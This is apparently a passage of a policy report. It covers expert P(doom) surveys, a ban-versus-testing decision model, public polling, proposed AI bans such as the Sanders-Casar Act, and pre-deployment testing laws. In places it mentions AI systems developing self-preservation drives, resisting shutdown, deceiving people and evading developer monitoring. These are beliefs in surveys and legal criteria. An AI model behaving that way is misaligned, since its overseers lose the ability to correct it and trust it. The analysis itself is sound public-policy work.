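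Surveys at least show how typical a given answer is. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 14.4 percent. Ana's 15 percent is close to the mean and three times the median. The answers are three years old, and researchers have learned a lot about AI since then.

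### What the experts disagree about

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to identify the beliefs behind experts' P(doom) estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and just under a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of them reached through a single fellowship program. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

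Participants rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from earlier interviews with AI researchers. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to about 120 percent, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the participants agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since someone who thinks the true risk is 2 percent can believe that Yudkowsky exaggerates and still want researchers to work on the problem.

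Field found two sets of beliefs that tended to go together. The first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", includes the beliefs that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", combines concern about catastrophe with the belief that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Of the whole sample, about 51 percent expected such drives to emerge, and 35 percent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI.

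The two clusters are tendencies, and many people hold a mixture of beliefs from both. Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, which is modest. The groups were far apart, though, on the question of switching AIs off. On a scale of agreement from 1 to 5, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers averaged 1.29. There were only about ten safety researchers, so their exact average means little, but it is near the bottom of the scale.

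Field also asked whether humanity should build AGI "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", or "as fast as possible". Most safety researchers, the most worried group in the survey, chose "eventually, but not soon". Beliefs still predicted preferences to some extent. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether misbehaving AIs can always be turned off, while those who chose "never" averaged 1.8.

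The least worried participants also knew the least about AI safety research. About 63 percent of the whole sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal will have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help it reach that goal. Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should begin by explaining its basic concepts. That may help, but the survey cannot show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because worried people also have more reason to read about them. The most worried participants also knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. The low response rate is another problem, because people interested in AI risk were probably more likely to answer an email about it.

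Some of the answers are also dated. About 42 percent of Field's experts thought AGI was too far away to worry about. Wennerberg recounts that by November 2026, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, was predicting that an AI could match an AI company's staff at research by some time in 2027.

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied experts' arguments in conversation rather than their survey answers. They used a group of language models to analyze arguments about AI made on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-running interview show. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, and labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. The researchers then compared "doomers" with "boomers", the study's name for techno-optimists, by pairing every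 pessimistic conclusion about extinction with every optimistic one from a different speaker.

In 82 percent of the pairs about extinction, the two conclusions contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent for AI's effect on jobs and 26 percent for its effect on human relationships. The disagreement over extinction is therefore unusually direct, and it was mainly about forecasts and causes. Values played a much larger part in the debate over relationships, where people disagreed about whether comfort from an artificial companion is real comfort.

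LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people will get a chance to correct their mistakes. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and defenses to keep pace. He expects people's own AI assistants to block other AIs' attempts to manipulate them, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that one failure could leave no chance to recover.

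Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the arguments they give a host may not be how they formed their opinions. The models also had to supply at least one unstated premise in about three-quarters of the arguments, although two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Still, the main finding fits Field's, whose clusters also consist largely of beliefs about how future AIs will behave. It also fits an earlier project in which people with opposing views spent months trying to resolve their differences. They hardly changed their minds, and they too disagreed mostly about what would happen.

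If that is right, doomers and their critics differ in how they expect the technology to behave, not in how much they care about human survival or progress. A person moves between the camps by changing their mind about that behavior.

### From a belief to a ban

People who want to ban AI development usually argue from the danger, and their opponents often reply that the danger is exaggerated. Both sides talk as if P(doom) decided the matter. Getting from a belief about extinction to support for a ban actually takes four premises:

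1. If governments do nothing new, the risk is high.
2. A ban would lower the risk.
3. A ban would lower it more than mandatory testing would.
4. The additional safety is worth the additional cost.

Only the claim that the risk is high is about P(doom), and assessing it requires an estimate that assumes no new policy. Someone who puts P(doom) at 1 percent because she expects governments to intervene has already counted the benefit of that intervention.

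To judge whether a ban would lower the risk, Ana also needs to estimate how much it would reduce the risk if it held and how likely it is to hold. A ban might fail because legislators repeal it, companies evade it, or another country builds the forbidden system anyway. Suppose a ban would halve the risk if it held and has a 40 percent chance of holding. On average, it removes 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, of the risk. Suppose mandatory testing would cut the risk by only a fifth but has a 70 percent chance of holding because it is less demanding. On average, it removes 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percent. These numbers are invented, and people who study the question would dispute them.

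If Ana's P(doom) is 15 percent, she can expect a ban to lower the risk to 12 percent and testing to lower it to 12.9 percent, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. But the ban also delays or gives up more of the good that the forbidden systems would have done, such as finding new medicines. To compare the two policies, she has to measure those missed benefits as a share of everything humanity would lose in the catastrophe. If the ban's additional missed benefits equal 0.6 percent of that loss, she should prefer the ban, because it reduces the risk by 0.9 points more than testing does. Her colleague Ben, whose P(doom) is 5 percent, should prefer testing, because the ban's advantage is only 0.3 points at his estimate. The break-even point is a P(doom) of 10 percent, where the ban's advantage, which is 6 percent of the initial risk, equals 0.6 points.

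With the numbers so far, people with a high P(doom) should want a ban and people with a low one should not, as many people assume. But if the ban has only a 25 percent chance of holding, it removes 12.5 percent of the risk, which is less than testing does. Testing is then the better choice at every P(doom), because a higher P(doom) makes both policies more valuable by the same factor. Someone who was 99 percent sure of extinction should still choose testing, even if the ban had no greater downsides than testing.

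| Chance that the ban holds | Share of the risk a ban removes | Share of the risk testing removes | The ban is the better choice if P(doom) is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 14% | never |
| 30% | 15% | 14% | 60% |
| 35% | 17.5% | 14% | 17% |
| 40% | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% | 5.5% |

The P(doom) at which a ban makes sense depends heavily on the chance that the ban holds. Raising that chance from 30 to 40 percent lowers the threshold from 60 percent to 10. The chance of holding needed to justify a ban depends much less on P(doom). Ana, whose P(doom) is 15 percent, should want a ban if it has at least a 36 percent chance of holding, while someone at 95 percent should want one if it has a little more than a 29 percent chance. If they agree on the chance that the ban holds, they should disagree about the ban only when that chance is between about 29 and 36 percent.

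Disputes among people worried about AI often depend on what they think is feasible. The AI Futures Project thinks that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would leave humanity "in a very bad position". It has described a plan for shutting down advanced AI, but it prefers one in which development continues more slowly until about 2040, ostensibly because a shutdown is, in Wennerberg's words, "not realistic". Wennerberg doubts that this is the whole reason and suspects that some of these forecasters find a future without superintelligence a little disappointing.

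The simple calculation ignores the harm a failed ban could do. A ban that drove research into secret laboratories, or into countries with laxer standards, might leave the world worse off than no ban. If a failed ban raised the risk by a tenth, the expected benefit of trying for one would fall from 20 percent of the risk to 14 percent, the same as testing, and the ban's extra cost would then count against it at every P(doom). The calculation also leaves out a point in the ban's favor, which is that governments could still require testing if the ban failed. With testing as a fallback, and the same 70 percent chance of holding, trying for a ban would remove about 28 percent of the risk, twice as much as testing alone. That assumes a failed ban would not make legislators less willing to require testing, which it might.

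The harm a ban would do is just as open to dispute. A figure of 0.6 percent means little until someone says what the loss at stake includes. A few years' delay is a tiny share of that loss if it includes all the generations that extinction would prevent, but a larger share if it includes only people now alive, some of whom will die while waiting for a cure.

The economists Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who chooses on behalf of all humanity. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk could not be eliminated, the planner might prefer to do without transformative AI, despite the enormous wealth it could create. This is because each additional dollar matters less to people who are already rich, so there is a limit to how much wealth can improve their lives. For example, if life today were 80 percent as good as it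 could be, even boundless wealth would add only the remaining 20 percent, and a planner who stood to lose everything should refuse any gamble with more than a 20 percent chance of extinction. The result reverses only if wealth can improve lives without limit, in which case enough growth can outweigh the danger.

This is a good argument that safety is worth large sacrifices. It is a weaker argument for a ban, because it assumes a planner whom everyone obeys, while real governments have to worry about whether a ban would hold. The policy Growiec and Prettner themselves recommend is more spending on safety and alignment research.

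A person can also support a ban without having a high P(doom). Someone who thinks advanced AI would do more harm than good even if it killed nobody, by taking jobs or concentrating power, would count losing the technology as a benefit of the ban. That person would prefer a ban to testing even at a P(doom) of zero, provided the ban was no less effective. Wennerberg mentions the conservative writer Gregory Conti, who wants to shut AI down and treat it much as the world treats human cloning, as something people know how to do but don't.

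A rough estimate of the probability of doom can be enough to decide whether to support a ban. If the break-even point is 10 percent, someone whose estimate runs from 20 to 80 percent can support a ban without narrowing that range. Aaronson's range of 5 to 50 percent includes 10 percent, so he would first have to decide what he means by doom.

### What the public supports

Pollsters usually ask people whether AI worries them, while probability estimates come from specialists. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll from late September 2026, found that 38 percent of American adults were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" could have a P(doom) of 1 percent or 50 percent. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and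 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

The same people then chose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down. News reports often add these together. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), for example, says that nearly eight in ten favored slowing or stopping. The sum is accurate, but most of the people in it chose slowing down. Since 73 percent of adults were concerned about human survival and only 30 percent wanted a halt, at least 43 percent were concerned but did not want one. Field's safety researchers also often fear catastrophe without supporting a ban.

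Two other polls that month found similar attitudes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. That question was about pace, so it cannot show how many of the 64 percent would support a ban, a testing law or simply more caution from the companies.

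Polls find much higher support when they ask about a pause by itself. In the summer of 2025, the polling company Verasight told 1,509 adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. The question offered no alternative to the pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reported that 67 percent were in favor and 16 percent against. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported nearly identical support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Because the bill combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, we can't tell from that figure how many voters would have supported either one alone.

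The best evidence of how much the alternative matters is *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. When voters had to choose between two policies, a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but lost to mandatory safety and security standards by 66 percent to 21. At least 42 percent of voters therefore chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. The institute concludes that many of them were rejecting the absence of rules more than they were calling for prohibition.

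Some of the swing may be due to how attractive the standards sounded, since the question said they would guard against bioweapons and AI evading human control. But the institute found a similar pattern with data centers, where it kept the wording of the ban the same. Support for keeping data centers out of the local area fell from 57 percent to 38 percent when the alternative was a data center with safety rules instead of one without. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, so its percentages are less reliable than those of the AP-NORC survey, which drew on a randomly selected panel. This matters less when comparing the same people's answers to different questions.

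Support for testing is higher and steadier. In the institute's poll, 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13 percent opposed it, with equal support among Democrats and Republicans. Quinnipiac found 86 percent in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, asked 2,000 adults in October 2025 whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before releasing them, and 76 percent said yes (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). Proving that a system is safe is a much stricter demand than testing it, and few of those who said yes can have considered what would happen if no company could do it. The group also lists this question directly after one about whether AI could help to build weapons or blackmail its users, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

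The people who support bans and the people who support testing are largely the same people. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent wanted to stop development and 86 percent wanted independent standards, so at least 16 percent of adults, more than half of those who wanted to stop, must have wanted both. More surprisingly, 82 percent in the AI Policy Institute's poll agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, yet 66 percent preferred standards to a ban. Taken literally, the first position is a ban that lifts once companies can show control. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48 percent of likely voters endorsed a rule against building superintelligence for now but chose standards when the alternative was called a "ban" or something close to it.

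## What a ban on AI development forbids

Voters may react differently to a "ban" and to a rule with the same effect partly because the word covers measures that have little in common. A law that stops builders from pouring concrete for a data center is a ban, and so is a treaty that stops everyone on Earth from training a model as large as GPT-4. Five features distinguish one development ban from another:

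1. What it covers, such as models above a certain size or only superintelligence.
2. Which stage it stops: building the hardware, training a model, or releasing it.
3. How long it lasts.
4. What would lift it.
5. Who decides when to lift it.

The last two can matter more than the stated length. A ban that is temporary on paper can last for decades if nobody meets the condition for ending it.

### The 2023 pause letter

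*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. More than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and AI researchers signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted it in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

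The pause would have stopped training but not release or use, so companies could still have sold models they had already trained. The letter gave no way to measure a model's power, so each lab would have had to judge whether its next model was more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories hoped the labs would use the pause to write shared safety rules with outside experts.

None of the leading labs paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but the company carried on with other work. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. That autumn, Britain held a safety summit and the United States introduced reporting rules, but neither imposed a moratorium. A lab that paused alone would have lost ground to its rivals, and nobody had set up a way to check who had paused. Most later proposals rely on governments from the start.

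### The Statement on Superintelligence

The same institute organized the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and there was "strong public buy-in", a demand that Sanders quoted in the U.S. Senate bill.

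The Statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Companies could keep building frontier models below that high threshold. But developers don't know exactly what a larger model will be able to do until they have trained it, so a company could cross it by accident. The Statement has no safety margin to prevent this.

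Both conditions are minimums, so a government could keep the prohibition even after they were met. The Statement doesn't say who would judge whether they had been. Scientific consensus looks distant, given that only 35 percent of the experts in Field's survey thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Public buy-in could mean a referendum or an opinion poll, and pollsters get very different answers depending on which alternatives they offer. This vagueness makes the Statement easier to sign. Someone who expects researchers to solve the problem in ten years can support it as a pause, while Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks they never will, can support it as, in effect, a permanent ban.

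### An international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the 2023 letter asked for too little, so he did not sign it. In an essay for *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted countries to track all advanced chips sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He reasoned that a halt would fail if even one country could safely ignore it.

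In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of 2024's most advanced AI chips without international monitoring. Frontier labs use many thousands. Yudkowsky and Soares would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI techniques, because those techniques let people do more with fewer chips.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, turned the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (single additions or multiplications). Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the limit. Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking chips and checking what people used them for. The halt would last until development could continue without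 the risk of catastrophe, and people could keep using existing models in the meantime. The institute's researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### The data center moratorium

Sanders introduced his data center bill on March 25, 2026, and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, the sponsors said the bill would allow time to create strong federal rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) reported that Sanders also wanted to slow the advance of AI.

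The moratorium would bar anyone from starting a new AI data center, finishing a half-built one or upgrading an old one, but companies could still train and sell models on the hardware they already had. The U.S. Senate text covers any facility used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it leaves undefined. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or enough power for very dense racks of servers. A large computing center that only simulated the weather and ran no AI models could therefore count as an AI data center.

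To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that the government reviews and approves AI products before their release. The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and make the companies share their wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could refuse them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

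Of the moratorium's conditions, only the approval requirement has much to do with extinction. Even if Congress settled every question about AI safety, it would still have to prevent job losses before anyone could build. But no Congress can bind a later one, so a new majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting the conditions. In practice, the conditions are the sponsors' opening terms in a negotiation.

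The bill's findings cover a similar mix of concerns. They include Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Most of the other warnings are about automation, one is about surveillance, and one is about a huge data center in Louisiana, so someone with a P(doom) of zero could agree with nearly all of the findings.

Sanders also cites Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as supporters of slowing down. Both said they would favor it if other countries did the same, but the moratorium would bind the United States regardless of what other countries did. To address this, the bill would forbid exports of chips and computers for AI data centers, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. *Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary, presents this as a way to promote global coordination on safety. Comparable laws would have to cover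 workers and the environment as well as safety, so probably no country would qualify at first, and the United States would cut off its allies along with its rivals.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and released the text on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, and as siding with "doomers". The Act contains a permanent ban, a temporary pause and an approval system to follow the pause.

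The Act's permanent ban covers building and deploying superintelligence. A system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Only new legislation could end the ban, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would let a prohibition end once scientists and the public were satisfied.

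The ban also covers less capable systems if they have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen quotes the definition in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The definition covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of these, including for use inside a company. The list includes the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. These clauses would stop a developer at the first warning sign, which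 gives the ban a safety margin that the Statement lacks.

The temporary pause applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. GPT-4 is usually estimated to exceed this threshold, so the Act would pause work on models that the 2023 letter would have allowed. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty, although AI companies would then have a strong incentive to lobby for the posts to be filled.

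After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before it began development and get final approval before releasing a model. If the model could hack once trained, the company would have broken the ban on precursors before it applied for approval, even if it had submitted its plan.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, may offer a way out of that position. It has the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous abilities as well as the destruction of any superintelligence. A company can only remove an ability from a model it still has, so the sponsors presumably did not mean the ban on possession to apply instantly in every case.

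Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which Common Dreams defines as losing the right to do business. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk. An engineer who trained a larger model knowing it might learn to hack could therefore be guilty even if she hoped it would not.

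The proposals differ on all five features:

| Proposal | What it covers | Stage it stops | How long it lasts | What would lift it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Models more powerful than GPT-4 | Training | At least six months | The end of the agreed period | The labs, or governments if the labs failed to act |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Development | No fixed term | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified |
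| Draft treaty | Runs above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Training and research | No fixed term | Development becoming safe | The member countries |
| Data center moratorium | AI data centers | Building hardware | No fixed term | Laws on safety, jobs and data centers | Congress |
| The Act's pause | Systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Development | Until the new rules are ready | A staffed department with clear rules | Mainly the department |
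| The Act's permanent ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor abilities | Development and deployment, including internal use | Permanent | New legislation | Congress |

### Would the Act ban today's models?

The sponsors' first definition of superintelligence was broader than the one they introduced. In the September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar included systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", along with any that someone could easily modify to do so. GPT-4 arguably met that standard in 2023. It could translate, write working code and summarize long documents, and OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. It did as well as an ordinary adult on many tasks but not as well as the best specialist in each, so whether it met the definition depends on whether "human" means the adult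 or the specialist.

By September 23 the definition no longer included "match", so a system had to exceed human performance in most domains. This excludes GPT-4 but perhaps not the best models of 2026. Axios noted that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such a system would meet the Act's definition or come very close. As Roll Call points out, people generally use "superintelligence" for something well beyond AGI, so the Act seems to cover less capable systems than its title suggests.

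Sanders's own description is narrower than the Act's. He wrote on X that superintelligence was "an artificial mind smarter than any human", capable of operating independently beyond our control. A model that outperformed typical people at most tasks, but that its owners could switch off at any time, would fit the Act's definition but not his.

The precursor clauses are more likely to catch existing models. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, and both capabilities are on the list. Schlangen concludes in Reason that, by the sponsors' account, the Act would outlaw the leading labs' current systems. He also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its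 research. He grants that whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

Schlangen's claim about hacking is well supported, because the sponsors list the ability and say that today's models have it. The research clause is less clear, because to "automate" AI research could mean doing all of a researcher's job or only some steps. The looser reading would include programs that tune a model's settings automatically, which researchers have used for years. What counts as deception is also unclear. Any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, but the sponsors probably meant systems that mislead the people in charge of them.

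Read literally, the Act would make it a crime to possess models that people already use every day. The draft treaty has a more alarming rationale, since it comes from an institute whose leaders think extinction is highly probable, but it would leave those models in use.

In a later interview, released on November 11, Casar called for a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He said it might attract Republican votes. The Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so a bill against it would have to define "automate".

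### Objections and replies

Critics of a ban worry about losing the benefits that advanced AI could bring. Casar told reporters that the Act would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". This answers the worry if the useful systems lack the forbidden abilities, but some may have them. A model that understands viruses well enough to design a vaccine may also be able to help make a virus more dangerous, and so might fall under the weapons clause.

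Some of the Act's supporters accept that the benefits could be enormous but still reject the gamble. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported support from several employees of AI companies. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Another, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. He said a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future", which supports a long pause more than a permanent prohibition.

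The sponsors also say they are holding companies to their own promises. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes pledges by Meta and OpenAI to stop development, and by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment, if their technology outpaced their safeguards. The sponsors complain that none of the three has done anything meaningful to honor its pledge and that all are racing ahead without proper precautions. Under the pledges, each company would decide for itself whether its technology had outpaced its safeguards, whereas the Act would pause everyone at once without waiting for such a finding.

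Another worry is that China or another rival would build superintelligence while a ban kept the United States from doing so. President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was ahead of China "by a lot". But finishing first is an advantage only if the winner can control what it builds, and Sanders fears that nobody can. If control is possible, a permanent American ban could be a serious mistake. A large lead would make a short pause less risky, but it would not protect a country that had stopped permanently.

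Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a reason to regulate American companies, but it doesn't settle what to do about foreign ones. The Act goes further and would require the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Sanders also urged Trump to work on limits with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. But the pause would begin immediately, whether or not China agreed.

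Others who take the danger seriously would start with an agreement with China. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit, but he called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Earlier that month he had urged Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

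How easy a ban is to enforce depends on which stage of development it forbids. A data center that uses as much power as a town is hard to hide, and so is a large training run, which takes thousands of chips and weeks of electricity. But as training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a fixed limit of 10²⁵ operations would allow more capable models every year. Governments could keep lowering the limit, as Yudkowsky wants, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers.

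Possession is harder to police because a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, whereas a nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard. To enforce the precursor clauses, officials would have to test the models, because a model's size and electricity use don't show whether it can deceive or hack.

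## What pre-deployment testing requires

Voters who reject a ban often say they would rather have testing, but two laws that require the same tests can have very different effects, depending on what happens afterwards. One might let a company release a model that failed every test, provided it published the results. The other might keep a harmless model off the market until an official had time to examine it.

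### Four rules that go by one name

Suppose a company has trained a model, and testers find that it can guide an untrained person through a difficult step in making a dangerous virus.

A test-and-publish rule lets the company decide whether to release a model. The company tests the model, or hires someone to do it, and compares the results with limits it has set for itself. It must tell the public how it tests and what it found, but the release is legal if the company's own policy allows it. To punish the company, the government must prove that the company lied, skipped a required step or broke its own policy.

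Under a test-and-report rule, a government agency receives the results and may also run its own tests. Officials would learn about the virus and could warn people, but they could not keep the model off the market. The company breaks the law only if it withholds the model or the information from the agency.

If a law gives an agency the power to block releases, a company can legally release a model unless the agency steps in. The agency has to show that the model is dangerous, and the company can usually make it defend the decision in court. The strength of such a law depends on how much danger the agency has to show and how soon the harm would have to occur.

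An approval regime shifts the burden of proof to the company, which may not release a model until it has shown an authority that the model meets a standard. An official who is unsure can refuse approval. The Sanders-Casar Act would set up such a regime once its pause ended.

A power to block and an approval regime differ most when the government does nothing. If the agency has too few testers, dangerous models can go on sale unexamined under a power to block, while harmless ones are kept waiting under an approval regime. Companies that wanted fast releases would therefore lobby to cut the agency's budget if it had a power to block, and to raise it if its approval were required.

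Staffing matters under weaker rules too. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release one if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have a real effect only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

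### The law in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a test-and-publish law, took effect in January 2026. It is milder than the bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law sets no score that a model must reach, so a company could adopt a reckless policy, though it would have to publish it.

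New York and Illinois have since enacted laws built on the same elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate such a model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and must then reduce any risks found and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can test a model itself, tell a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a company that refuses. The Act therefore combines testing and reporting with a power to block. Developers don't need permission to release a model, so the Commission is more likely to use that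 power after a release than before one.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The United States has no federal testing law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft also covered workers, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its rules for frontier models were mainly about transparency, like California's, and would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State laws count it as a safety incident when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but the draft did not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

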